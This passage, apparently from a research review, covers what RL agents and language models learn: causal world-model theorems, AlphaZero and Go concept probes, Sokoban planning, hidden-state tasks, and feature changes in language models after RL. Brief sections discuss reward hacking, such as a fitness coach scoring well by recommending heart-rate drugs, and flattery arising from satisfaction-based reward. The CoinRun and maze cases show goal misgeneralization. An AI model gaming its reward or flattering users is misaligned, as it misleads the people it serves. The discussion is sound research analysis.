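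By watching, Lampinen and colleagues' network learned how to experiment. It still had to intervene during the test, because observation alone was not enough to discover how a new system worked. The causal systems were small and had no feedback loops, and Lampinen and colleagues don't claim that passive learning is as good as active learning.

### What a capable agent must have learned

Two theorems show what an agent must have learned, given what it can do and regardless of how it was trained.

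Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust agents learn causal world models*, consider an agent that makes a single decision in an environment of causally linked variables. The decision affects the agent's score but not the variables that the score depends on, as when a doctor judges how ill a patient is. Someone may intervene on any of these variables, and the agent is told what has changed but can't retrain. They prove that if the agent still chooses optimally after every such change, its choices are enough to reconstruct the causal links and probabilities among everything that influences the score. This holds for almost all environments, except finely balanced ones. If the agent falls slightly short of optimal, the reconstruction is slightly wrong and may miss weak links. In their example, a doctor moves to a ward where the patients have all had a certain treatment. To keep judging well there,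 the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how the diseases cause symptoms.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, drop the changes to the environment and vary the agent's goals. The agent sees the whole state of a finite environment whose rules stay fixed and where every state is reachable from every other. It receives goals made of up to *n* steps and succeeds at least 1 − δ times as often as the best possible agent. From its choices alone, one can then estimate *P*, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to a given result, with an error of at most

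$$\sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}$$

For a probability of one half and δ = 0.1, this is about 0.24 for goals of 11 steps and 0.07 for goals of 101. The method offers the agent a choice between two goals that it cannot both achieve. For instance, a robot might choose between making a box slide in at most three of ten pushes and making it slide in more than three. A competent robot goes for the likelier result, and its first action shows which one it chose. The threshold at which its choice switches gives an estimate of the probability that a push makes the box slide.

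The method fails for agents with only immediate goals. Richens and colleagues prove that such an agent can act optimally even when its choices carry no information about the probabilities. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the main result to agents that see only part of their environment.

Neither theorem favours interaction over imitation, because both apply to any agent with the required competence, however it was trained. Richens and colleagues' test agents, for example, learned from recordings of random actions. Theorems of this kind rule out an agent that performs well over long tasks or many changes with no information about how its world works.

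The theorems leave much open about reference. Richens and colleagues note that the theorems prove a policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent uses the model for planning or knows what it contains. The method also expresses the agent's goals in terms of the environment's states and interprets the agent's responses in the same terms. The proof therefore assumes that goals are already matched to the right states, which is what a theory of reference has to explain. Newman's construction showed that structure alone cannot determine this matching.

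Richens and Everitt's result, if extended to answer keys, implies that an agent scored on matching the key must learn how the key's contents relate to the true answers in order to keep scoring well when it is told about misprints. An agent scored on correctness doesn't need this knowledge. But the theorem assumes a given score, so it cannot determine which of the two agents a developer has trained.

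### The era of experience

Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, make the best-known case that AI systems should learn mainly from the results of their own actions. They argue that human data is running out in fields such as mathematics and coding, and that it doesn't contain discoveries people haven't made yet. AlphaProof, a system that learned to prove theorems, began with about a hundred thousand formal proofs that people had written, then generated a hundred million more by interacting with a program that checks proofs.

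Silver and Sutton argue that an agent trained on an expert's judgements of cake recipes can't discover a recipe that the expert undervalues, because the expert judges each recipe before anyone has baked the cake. They call a reward grounded if it comes from consequences in the environment, and a person who has eaten the cake can supply one. They also warn that an agent confined to human thought becomes an "echo chamber". An agent trained on the ideas of 5,000 years ago might have explained physical events by spirits, and people got past such ideas only by testing them against the world. In Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*, Sutton and his co-founder Javed add that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. The model that recommends fresh air on Mars would illustrate this need.

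The historical argument is a stronger case for acting than for learning from reward. Someone has to run the experiment that overturns an old idea, but Lampinen and colleagues' results suggest that a system could learn from text how to run it. AlphaProof also started from human proofs, and its checker applied rules that people had written. Silver and Sutton themselves expect a small amount of human data to guide a large amount of autonomous learning.

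A more serious objection is that an agent can interact with the world without learning the concept its developer had in mind. In *“The Era of Experience” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, Steven Byrnes accepts that powerful AI systems will be RL agents but disputes that making them care about human welfare is straightforward. He argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that failures to specify the right goal will return because programmers write reward functions in code, not in natural language. In Silver and Sutton's own example, a user asks for help to become fitter, and the reward combines the user's heart rate, hours of sleep and number of steps. These are facts about the user's body and movements, but none of them is fitness. Some blood-pressure drugs lower the resting heart rate without making anyone fitter, so an agent that learned to recommend them could score well.

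Silver and Sutton anticipate part of this and suggest using the user's reports of satisfaction to adjust the reward as the agent learns. Such reports can correct errors the user notices. But training then selects partly for user satisfaction, and a coach can satisfy people by flattering them.

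## What agents trained by reward from scratch represent

A fitness coach built on a language model would have learned from text what people mean by "fitness" before it received any reward. Researchers have also examined the internal states of agents that began with random weights and learned only from games and puzzles, to find out what reward can teach without prior learning from text. These agents have no words, so their states cannot get their reference from how people use words. If those states are about anything, they are about it because of what happened when the agents acted.

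### Human chess concepts without human games

DeepMind's program AlphaZero learned to play chess better than any person without seeing a human game. Given a position, its network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of who will win. A search procedure uses the network to look several moves ahead and find better moves than the network would choose alone. AlphaZero plays against itself, and training adjusts the network to predict the search's choices and the results of the games. Much of this training is formally prediction, but the network predicts its own play as improved by search, and the rules of chess alone determine the results.

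McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, used linear probes to look for human concepts in the network. Some of the concepts came from Stockfish, a conventional chess engine with hand-written formulas for ideas such as king safety and mobility (how freely the pieces can move). The researchers wrote another 116. They fitted probes on positions from 100,000 human games, at every layer and at many points in a million-step training run. For comparison, they fitted the same probes to the raw board and to the untrained network.

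For many concepts, the probes did poorly until about step 32,000, then improved quickly. In a longer version from 2021, McGrath and colleagues report that probes recovered Stockfish's overall score with an *R*<sup>2</sup> above 0.75 from step 64,000 onwards.

The researchers also used the human concepts to predict AlphaZero's estimate of who would win. Material, the total value of each side's pieces, already helped at step 2,000. King safety, threats and mobility began to help only after step 8,000, and became important from about step 32,000. The relative values of the pieces settled near those beginners learn. Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and one of the researchers, compared games between versions of AlphaZero before he saw these results. He thought the version from step 16,000 handled material crudely, and that the main advance between steps 32,000 and 64,000 was in king safety.

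The overlap probably exists because people and AlphaZero play by the same rules. A player who is a rook ahead usually wins, so keeping track of rooks helps any network that must predict results. Where the rules don't favour one choice, different training runs favoured different moves. Experts consider two of Black's replies in the Ruy Lopez opening about equally good. In four training runs, AlphaZero gave one reply probabilities of 93%, 89%, 8% and 6%, and the other 2%, 5%, 86% and 89%. The choice made little difference to the results, so chance events early in training probably determined which reply each run favoured.

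The match with human concepts is also incomplete. Some concepts, mostly about pawns, were hard or impossible to read from the network, although the probes may have been too restricted to find them. In the 12 positions where the probe for Stockfish's score most overrated White compared with Stockfish, Black's queen could be captured. The network had apparently taken the capture into account, whereas Stockfish leaves such captures to its search. The probe was therefore reading something close to Stockfish's score but better suited to how AlphaZero chooses moves. McGrath and colleagues did not edit the activations, so their results don't show how the network uses what the probes found.

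### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Looking for human concepts in a model can find only what people already know. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, started from AlphaZero's choices instead. For each position, they compared the line of play that AlphaZero's search chose with lines it rejected. If a direction in the activations was consistently stronger along the chosen line, they treated it as a candidate concept.

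Most candidates were of little use, so the researchers filtered them. They kept a concept only if an earlier version of AlphaZero chose better moves in new examples after training on example positions for that concept. They also required that activations from AlphaZero's games reconstruct the concept's direction better than activations from human games did.

Four leading grandmasters then tried puzzles based on the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions and tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Together they solved 13 of 52 puzzles before studying the solutions and 24 of 51 afterward. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2.

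In one puzzle, a grandmaster moved a bishop directly to a good square. AlphaZero first used the bishop to provoke a pawn move that weakened Black's king, then retreated it to the same square. That weakness let White give up the queen several moves later and still have the better position. Chess players know about provoking weaknesses and sacrificing queens, but the grandmasters found AlphaZero's way of combining such ideas unfamiliar. In a longer version of the paper from 2023, Schut and colleagues suggest that people rely on rules of thumb that AlphaZero never learned, such as bringing the king to safety early.

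This is modest evidence that reward can produce concepts that are new to people but that people can learn. The study had only four players and no comparison group that practised on unrelated puzzles. Schut and colleagues note that the lesson may simply have prompted the players to look for stranger moves. A puzzle also counted as solved only if the player chose AlphaZero's move, so the scores measure agreement with AlphaZero. Since the researchers had selected the concepts for being teachable, we can infer little from the result about what else AlphaZero represents.

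### Copying Go games and playing them

Neither study shows what a network would have learned from human games. *Understanding Game-Playing Agents with Natural Language Annotations* (Tomlin, He and Klein, 2022) compares two Go networks, one trained by imitation on 228,000 games and the other, ELF OpenGo, trained by reinforcement in the manner of AlphaZero. The researchers collected about 9,500 games with move comments by experienced players. They then trained linear probes to predict from each network's activations whether the comment on a position used a given Go term.

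Each score below is the probability that a probe ranks a position whose comment uses the term higher than one whose comment doesn't. Random guessing would score 0.5.

| Term | Imitation | Reinforcement |
|---|---|---|
| Pincer (an attack on a stone approaching a corner) | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Joseki (a standard local sequence of moves) | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| Ko (a repeating capture) | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Eye (an empty space surrounded by one colour) | 0.67 | 0.73 |
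| Cut (a move that separates two groups) | 0.64 | 0.65 |

The two networks' scores had a correlation of 0.97 across all the words tested. Part of this agreement comes from the comments, because annotators often don't mention what is obvious, and a term they mention unpredictably will be hard to predict from any network. But the probes did much better on Go terms than on ordinary words, and better on the imitation network than on an untrained copy of it.

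The two networks differ in data source, criterion of success, design, playing strength and input. ELF OpenGo, for example, receives some of the game's history, which may explain its advantage on ko. With so many differences, the similarity is more informative than the small gaps. It suggests that the structure of Go has more influence than the training signal on which of these concepts a network encodes. The networks may still use the concepts for different purposes, since a network that copies people has to recognise a ko to predict what they will play there, while one that plays to win has to recognise it to choose a good move.

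### Plans in a box-pushing agent

Most of the chess and Go concepts describe the current position on the board. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) looked for internal states that represent the future. They studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes four boxes onto four targets inside a walled grid. The player can't pull boxes, so one careless push can make the puzzle unsolvable. The agent learned from reward over 250 million moves, without being given a search procedure or a separate model of the game.

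The researchers labelled each square of the grid by whether the agent later pushed a box off it and, if so, in which direction. They did the same for the agent's own steps onto the square. They could assign these labels only after watching the whole attempt. A probe that received the 32 activations for one square predicted its labels far better than a probe that received the square's contents.

Together, the predictions for all the squares usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The researchers could watch these routes develop while the agent was computing. Several parts of a route grew at once, forwards from a box and backwards from a target. In one level, the agent began with an obvious short route that would not work, then replaced it with a longer one.

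A state that indicates "this box will go left" could be a plan or just a forecast of the agent's habits. By editing such states, Bush and colleagues could steer the agent into forming and carrying out different plans, as one would expect if the agent acts on these states. No one had labelled routes for the agent or told it to plan, so reward alone can produce states that concern boxes and squares several moves ahead and that the agent uses because of what they indicate.

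### When reward fails to teach the state

The Sokoban agent can see the whole board at every step. A task is harder if the agent must keep track of something it never sees. In *When Does Reward Teach State?*, Allchin (2026) built small tasks of this kind to measure separately how much reward an agent earns and how much of the hidden state it represents.

Each task is a finite automaton, a machine with a few states that moves from one to another as it receives symbols. In the parity task, the symbols are 0 and 1, and the state is whether the number of 1s so far is odd or even. Half the time the agent chooses the next symbol, and otherwise the environment picks one at random. The agent sees every symbol, whether it is its turn, and how many steps remain, but never the state. The agent scores 1 if the automaton ends in an accepting state, which for parity means an even number of 1s, and 0 otherwise.

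Because the automaton is known, Allchin can calculate the best possible result. Let *V*(*q*, *r*) be the probability of success from state *q* with *r* steps left. With no steps left, *V* is 1 for accepting states and 0 for the others. Before that,

$$V(q,r) = c\,\max_a V(\delta(q,a),\,r-1) + (1-c)\,\operatorname{mean}_a V(\delta(q,a),\,r-1)$$

where *c* is the probability that the agent chooses the symbol, and δ(*q*, *a*) is the state that follows *q* after symbol *a*. In the parity task, an ideal player who chooses the last symbol can always make the count even. If the environment chooses it, the result is a coin toss. With *c* at one half, the ideal player therefore succeeds 75% of the time. Random play succeeds 50% of the time, or 0.67 of the optimum. Allchin reports reward as this kind of fraction, so that 1 means perfect play on any task.

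The agents were mostly small recurrent networks, which read one symbol at a time and carry a memory forward. A linear probe then tested whether the automaton's state could be read from the network. The same kind of network learned to report the state perfectly when Allchin trained it on the correct answers, so a low probe score after RL means that the network could have represented the state but didn't learn to from reward.

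The results depended heavily on the training algorithm. A2C is closely related to REINFORCE, and PPO is a stronger, widely used method. Besides parity, the table covers a task in which the symbols form a binary number and the agent succeeds if that number is divisible by 3. The probe columns show how much more accurate the probes were than always guessing the most common state.

| | Parity: reward | Parity: probe | Divisible by 3: reward | Divisible by 3: probe |
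|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random play | 0.67 | n/a | 0.48 | n/a |
| A2C | 0.66 | +0.01 | 0.51 | +0.02 |
| PPO | 0.79 | +0.13 | 0.96 | +0.34 |

With five times as much training, A2C also solved the division task, and its probe score rose to +0.34. It still did no better than random play on parity. Someone who had tested only A2C on parity might have concluded that reward cannot teach an agent to represent a hidden state.

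PPO also did worse as the counting became harder. Allchin compared it with a version that received the true state as an extra training target. When the divisor was 3, reward alone taught PPO 99% as much about the state as the extra target did. The figure was between 52% and 61% for divisors of 5, 7 and 9, and 31% for 11.

### An early action that the score never reflects

Parity is a permutation automaton, which means no symbol leads from two different states to the same one. A 1 swaps odd and even, and a 0 leaves the state unchanged, so the state always depends on the whole history. An automaton that records only whether the last symbol was a 0 also has two states, but each new symbol sets the state regardless of what came before, so an agent needs to remember only one symbol.

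Allchin generated 153 new automata, checked that the network could represent their states, and trained PPO agents on each from five random starts. An automaton counted as a failure if the probe recovered, on average, less than half of the possible improvement over guessing the most common state. For example, if that guess was right 40% of the time, the probe had to average at least 70% accuracy to pass. Of the 103 permutation automata, 86 failed, compared with 20 of the 50 others.

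One possible reason is that the score contains little information about early actions. In parity, a single random symbol later makes odd and even equally likely, whatever the agent did before. An early choice affects the result only if the agent also chooses every symbol after it. If the agent chooses each symbol with probability *c*, it chooses all *s* remaining symbols with probability *c<sup>s</sup>*, which is about one in a thousand for ten symbols when *c* is one half. Allchin proves that the training signal for an early choice shrinks at least this fast for an agent that has not yet learned to react to later symbols. The proof doesn't cover agents that do react, and Allchin presents this as a candidate explanation.

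Of the 106 automata whose state the agents failed to learn, only 2 had an average reward of at least 0.85, so agents here rarely scored well through a shortcut without representing the state of their task. On a task that required the sequence to end in 1000, the probe read the state well, but the agent still achieved only 0.41 of the best possible reward. The score alone was therefore not enough to tell whether an agent lacked the state or failed to use it well.

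### Adding something to predict

Allchin also tested whether a prediction loss would help. Predicting the current symbol added nothing on parity or division by 3, which makes sense because the environment's symbols are random and don't depend on the state. Allchin then added an extra symbol to what the agent saw at each step. It revealed the state 10% of the time and was noise otherwise. These are the results for division by 5, where PPO had struggled:

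| | Reward | Probe |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction loss, extra symbol always noise | 0.50 | +0.14 |
| Extra symbol informative 10% of the time, no prediction loss | 0.90 | +0.38 |
| Extra symbol informative 10% of the time, with prediction loss | 0.93 | +0.47 |

Most of the improvement came from the information in the extra symbol, which helped even when reward was the only training signal. Training the agent to predict the symbol added a smaller improvement. This gain was larger on sequences much longer than those in training, where reward rose from 0.61 to 0.80. Prediction therefore helped teach the state when its target depended on the state, but a prediction task was not enough by itself.

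The study is small and comes from a single independent researcher. The main networks have about 63,000 weights, most of the tasks are artificial, and the 153 automata over-represent the difficult kind. All seven automata that Allchin derived from records of real procedures, such as loan applications and hospital billing, were easy to learn. In a preliminary test with language models of up to 7 billion weights, part of the state was readable before RL began, and no model earned a high reward without it. The study is still unusually useful because few others vary the reward, the observations and the prediction loss separately in tasks where the true state is known.

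IRIS and DIAMOND learn to simulate Atari games from recorded play, so that an agent can practise inside the simulation. Zhang (2026), in *What Do World Models Learn in RL?*, probed both simulators on Breakout and Pong. In Breakout, linear probes recovered the ball's horizontal position with an *R*<sup>2</sup> of 0.85 in IRIS and 0.81 in DIAMOND, and its vertical position with 0.58 and 0.57. In Pong, the best figures for the ball were 0.97 and 0.98. The same probes failed on untrained networks, and the ball probes also failed on raw pixels. Probes for the paddle and the score were almost perfect on both the simulators and raw pixels, so they are little evidence of what the simulators learned.

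These findings give qualified support to the claim that predicting the results of play can produce a representation of the game. In IRIS, probes on the part that compresses single frames already scored 0.83 for the ball's horizontal position in Breakout, so predicting later frames added very little. Zhang also edited the activations along the probes' directions and found that larger edits changed the predictions more. But the test measured how much the predictions changed, not whether they showed the ball in its new position. The edits to Othello-GPT were better evidence because its predicted moves matched the edited board.

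### The coin at the end of the level

A system can represent its surroundings well and still pursue the wrong goal. The standard demonstration uses CoinRun, a video game in which the player starts at the left, avoids monsters and other obstacles, and collects a coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) gave agents 10 points for collecting the coin and nothing for anything else. During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, next to a wall. When the researchers moved it to random places, agents often ran past it to the end. They avoided obstacles as skilfully as before, so they had kept their abilities but were using them to reach the wrong place.

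The reward was correct, since it paid for the coin and only the coin. To see why this was not enough, let τ be a complete attempt at a level, *R*<sub>coin</sub> a score for touching the coin, and *R*<sub>end</sub> a score for reaching the end. If the two scores are equal for every attempt that occurs in training, then

$$\sum_\tau R_{\text{coin}}(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau) = \sum_\tau R_{\text{end}}(\tau)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(\tau)$$

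and every update to the weights is the same. Suppose one developer wants an agent that collects coins and another wants one that finishes levels. If they start from the same random weights and use the same levels, they will train the same agent. At most one of them will be satisfied when the coin moves.

Reward can therefore teach an agent a distinction only if the distinction affected the score. Other distinctions depend on whatever else shapes the network, including its design, its starting weights and how easy each property is to detect. In CoinRun, the end of a level is always to the right, while a coin has to be found on the screen, so running right was presumably easier to learn. Judging by the hidden-automaton results, reward may also fail to teach a distinction that affected the score if the effect was too weak.

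More training of the same kind doesn't help. *CoinRun* (2023) repeated the experiment with 100,000 levels and 200 million steps. Its standard agent did only 3.63% better than a baseline, and that gain may just reflect skill at avoiding obstacles. But Langosco and colleagues found that agents ignored the coin less often when more of the training levels had it in a random place. In *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), Shah, Varma and colleagues placed the coin at random within the last fifth of each level, and the resulting agent collected coins anywhere. The training levels did not need to cover every place where the coin might later appear, as long as the coin was sometimes away from the end of the level.

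Extra observations without reward can also help. A modified agent in *CoinRun* kept training in levels where the coin was in a different place, without being told its score there, and learned to pursue the coin. The agent could tell from these levels that the coin and the end of the level were different things, but not which one had earned the points, so its preference for the coin must have come from the design of the learning method.

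Philosophers debate whether the frog's detector represents *fly* or *small dark moving thing*, and a similar question arises for the CoinRun agent. On Millikan's theory, the state that drives the agent to the right may well be about the coin, because running right led to reward by getting the agent to the coin. The agent would then be seeking coins but mistaken about where they are. But it runs past coins in plain view. For a developer, "it goes to the end of the level" is a better description, because it predicts what the agent will do next.

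An agent can also end up with both goals. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examined a network that moves a mouse through mazes and was trained with the cheese always near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere in new mazes, the mouse sometimes went to the cheese and sometimes to the corner. The researchers found activations that tracked the cheese, and editing them partly redirected the mouse to places they chose. They also measured how adding cheese to a maze changed the activations, then subtracted that change while the mouse was moving. In many mazes the mouse then behaved as if there were no cheese, though in a few it did not.

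This network had a state that tracked the cheese and influenced where the mouse went, but the mouse still often headed for an empty corner. A researcher who found only this state, and confirmed by editing it that the network used it, could easily have concluded that the mouse was seeking cheese.

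## What reinforcement learning changes inside a model that has already learned from text

Unlike the chess, Sokoban and CoinRun agents, a language model begins reinforcement learning (RL) with features it has already learned from text. On Dretske's theory, what a state *C* refers to depends on whether *C* was one of those features. Researchers have recently begun to compare language models' features before and after RL, which gives some evidence of how much RL creates new features rather than reusing existing ones.

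### Comparing features across models

One unit in a network often responds to many unrelated things, so researchers separate activations into features with a sparse autoencoder. This is a small network that learns a large dictionary of directions and rebuilds each list of activations from only a few of them. Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, used the form

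$$z = \mathrm{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

where *x* is the list of activations, x̂ is the rebuilt version, and the *W*s and *b*s are adjustable numbers. TopK keeps the *k* largest values and sets the rest to zero. Each column of *W*<sub>dec</sub> is the direction of one feature, and *z* gives the strength of each feature. Their main dictionary had 12,288 features, with 32 active at a time.

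Feature numbering in an autoencoder is arbitrary, so when two models each have their own autoencoder, feature 500 in one may be unrelated to feature 500 in the other. Du and colleagues therefore trained a single autoencoder on activations from the model before RL and from every saved checkpoint of the RL run, then froze it. They could then measure a feature's drift, which is its average strength at the end of RL minus its average strength at the start.

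A crosscoder extends this idea to models that may encode the same feature along different directions. It reads several models' activations on the same text and computes one shared set of feature strengths, but has a separate set of directions for each model. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does Reinforcement Learning Generalize?*, measured how specific feature *k* is to the trained model with

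$$s_k = \frac{\lVert W_k^{\text{trained}} \rVert_1}{\lVert W_k^{\text{base}} \rVert_1 + \lVert W_k^{\text{trained}} \rVert_1}$$

where *W<sub>k</sub>* is the feature's direction in each model and the double bars stand for its size, the sum of its absolute values. A score of 0.5 means that the models share the feature equally. A score near 1 means that only the trained model has it, and a score near 0 means that training removed it. To compare three models at once, Shi and colleagues divided each size by the sum of all three.

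These methods can miss new features. The formula compares only sizes, so a feature could point in quite different directions in the two models and still score 0.5. Du and colleagues' autoencoder left about 52% of the variation in the activations unexplained, which could include new features. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) describes a test on ten models fine-tuned to have narrow, known behaviours. One standard crosscoder found a feature responsible for the behaviour in only five of the models and another in only four, while a version designed to look for differences found one in all ten.

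### Imitation and reinforcement from the same base model

Shi and colleagues trained copies of the same base models on the same 47,000 maths problems. For supervised fine-tuning, a larger model wrote worked solutions, and a copy learned to predict the ones that reached the right answer. For RL, a copy wrote its own solutions, and a program scored the final answers against a key. The table shows the percentage of correct answers on two maths tests and two general knowledge tests.

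| Model | MATH500 | AIME 2024 | CommonsenseQA | SciQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, base | 26.0 | 13.3 | 20.1 | 78.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 68.4 | 13.3 | 19.6 | 51.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, RL | 77.0 | 26.7 | 50.5 | 89.5 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, base | 40.0 | 10.0 | 77.6 | 86.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 69.2 | 13.3 | 30.1 | 79.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, RL | 71.4 | 20.0 | 76.1 | 90.7 |

Fine-tuning and RL both improved maths performance, but fine-tuning often damaged general knowledge, while RL mostly did not. The smaller model's large RL gain on CommonsenseQA may partly reflect a change in how it answers rather than in what it knows. Its starting score of 20.1% is about what guessing would give on a five-option test.

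The crosscoders showed a similar contrast. Most features scored near 0.5 after either kind of training, but fine-tuning produced many features with scores above 0.8 and nearly eliminated some of the base model's features, while RL produced few features at either extreme. The pattern also appeared when Shi and colleagues used one crosscoder for all three models, and when they repeated the experiment with a Llama model.

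The two training runs differed in too many ways to show that imitation builds new concepts and reward preserves old ones. The fine-tuned model copied another model's solutions, whereas the RL model learned from its own. Fine-tuning also used a learning rate 50 times as high. Shenfeld and colleagues' results on forgetting suggest that RL may have preserved the old features because the model was learning from its own text.

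Shi and colleagues also looked for the features behind RL's broader gains. They took questions that the base model got wrong and the RL model got right, and kept the features that were consistently stronger in the RL model across five tests. This left 50 features in the smaller model and 16 in the larger one. Setting these features to zero made the RL models fail 14% to 46% of the questions, depending on the test. Strengthening them in the base models corrected 12.5% to 56% of the wrong answers.

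The second result is weaker than it looks. The base model had got all these questions wrong, so any edit that made it guess at random would correct about a quarter of those with four options and half of those with two. The edit did no better than guessing on two tests that Shi and colleagues had not used to choose the features. It corrected 23% and 24% of the questions in LogiQA, which has four options, and 28% and 33% in PIQA, which has two. The 56% for the larger model on SciQ, which has four options, is better evidence that the features matter, but a comparison with randomly chosen features would have made the case much clearer.

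### A few features and an answer wrapper

Du and colleagues followed a smaller model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, through 600 steps of RL on maths problems. The model had already been trained as an assistant. Only about ten features changed greatly, and the largest drift at layer 27, near the output, was more than four times the largest at layer 6. The features that grew stronger responded to arithmetic operators, paragraph breaks, the start of a new step and the markers around formulas. Those that weakened responded to the people, objects and units in the problems, or to connecting text.

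The emphasis on formatting arose because the program gave a point only if the answer was correct and inside a special wrapper, such as a pair of answer tags. In one case, the model before RL correctly worked out that the answer was 7 but got no point because it left out the wrapper. After RL, it did essentially the same arithmetic and added the wrapper.

To test whether the strengthened features caused this change, Du and colleagues added the features' directions to the pre-RL model's activations, a method called steering.

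| | Correct and wrapped | Correct, wrapped or not | Wrapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before RL | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Before RL, with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After RL | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering matched RL on all three measures, within the margin of error, and steering in random directions did not have the same effect. Du and colleagues say that steering recovered around 80% of RL's gain. But most of that gain came from formatting answers the model could already work out, so we can learn little from this result about how RL improves reasoning.

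Performance plateaued early because the training schedule steadily lowered the learning rate. When Du and colleagues continued for another 2,000 steps at a constant rate, the share of correct answers, wrapped or not, reached 40.8%, compared with 30.0% for the original model in the same test. The formatting had changed first, with about 86% of the total strengthening of features complete within 50 steps, so researchers who stopped early would have seen mostly changes in formatting.

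Du and colleagues also announce a synthetic test of whether RL can create new features, using features known in advance, but they don't report its design or results. The Sokoban agent learned its features from scratch through RL, but it is still unknown whether RL also creates features in a model that already has some it could use instead.

### Fewer directions, but not necessarily fewer concepts

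A model's activations can also change as a whole without any single feature standing out. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions the activations effectively use. If *p<sub>i</sub>* is the share of the variation along direction *i*, the effective rank is

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i\Big)$$

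The effective rank is 4 when four directions account for equal shares of the variation, and about 2.6 when one accounts for 70% and the others for 10% each.

In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the effective rank rose during supervised fine-tuning and again during DPO, then fell during RL that used a program to check the model's outputs. DPO and supervised fine-tuning have different objectives, but both learn from a fixed dataset, so this may be another sign that the source of the data matters. The evidence is weak because the three stages were run in sequence on a single model.

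A lower effective rank doesn't mean that the model has lost concepts. In another model, Li and colleagues removed the ten directions with the most variation, and the score on SciQ fell only from 97.0% to 96.6%. When they kept only those ten, the score fell to 15.5%. Much of what the model needed was therefore in directions with little variation, which contribute little to the effective rank.

In *Capsule Lens*, Tang, Saini and colleagues (2026) followed individual concepts instead. For each concept, they fitted a cone around the average direction of its examples' activations and recorded the range of the activations' sizes. During RL on 500 maths problems, most of the 18 concepts barely moved. A few became more concentrated, including the one for minutes as a unit of time, whose cone narrowed noticeably near the output. This agrees with Du and colleagues' results, but the two groups share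 several members. The training also raised accuracy only from 51.2% to 53.6%, so most concepts would probably have changed little in this run even if RL generally changes concepts more.

### New abilities or better odds

If RL mostly reuses features from pretraining, one might expect it to make existing abilities more reliable without adding new ones. Researchers have argued about this since Yang Yue and others reported in 2025 that base models catch up with their RL-trained versions when both get enough attempts. The usual measure is pass@*k*, the chance that at least one of *k* attempts succeeds. For a problem that a model solves with probability *p* on each attempt,

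$$\text{pass@}k = 1 - (1-p)^k$$

A model that solves a problem 5% of the time has a 96% chance of solving it at least once in 64 attempts. Yue and others concluded that reinforcement learning (RL) mainly makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce. Mingjie Liu and others disagreed, reporting in the same year that prolonged RL can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

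Du and colleagues' results support the first view for easy problems. They took 29 grade-school maths problems that a 1.5-billion-weight model got right after RL. Before RL, the model got them all wrong when it always chose its most probable next token. But when they sampled the original model 64 times on each problem, it solved all 29 at least once, and about 24% of its individual attempts were right.

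In *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested a 4-billion-weight model on 120 problems from the AIME, a difficult American school competition. RL raised the model's success rate on a single attempt from 10.0% to 19.3%. With 256 attempts per problem, the base model solved 61.6% of them and the RL model 61.4%.

They then let the base model write the solutions but substituted the RL model's token wherever the two models' most probable next tokens differed, which happened at about 4% of positions. This raised the base model's success rate to 18.4%, recovering about 90% of the gain from RL. Every solution now began with "Alright", and forcing the base model to start with that word recovered 35% of the gain by itself. The rest of the recovered gain came from later replacements. The RL model often wrote "Wait" before checking its work, but forcing the base model to write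 "Wait" at fixed points more than halved its success rate. The timing of the checks apparently mattered, and most of the useful replacements were ordinary words anyway.

With 256 attempts, the mixture of the two models solved 67.5% of the problems, clearly more than the RL model alone. Its lead over the base model could be due to chance. The result suggests that the RL model's own pass@256 score understates how good its choices are, because RL also reduced the variety of its solutions. Zhang and colleagues caution that the result does not show that RL created new ways of reasoning.

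Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, explain how this loss of variety can hide new abilities. In typical training, the model makes eight attempts at each problem. If one succeeds, the estimated success rate is one in eight, and a model with that rate would almost certainly solve the problem at least once in 256 attempts. Further training on the problem can therefore hardly raise pass@256, the share of problems solved within 256 attempts, but it still narrows the range of solutions the model produces. In their experiment, training from the 5th to the 20th pass through the data raised single-attempt success on two tests from only 37.3% to 37.7%, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

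During such training, the model learned to solve some problems that the base model had failed in all 256 attempts, but it lost the ability to solve a larger number. When Chen and colleagues updated the model only on problems where all eight attempts had failed, its pass@256, the share of problems solved at least once in 256 attempts, rose above the base model's on difficult tests. A drop in average pass@256 therefore doesn't show that RL taught the model nothing new.

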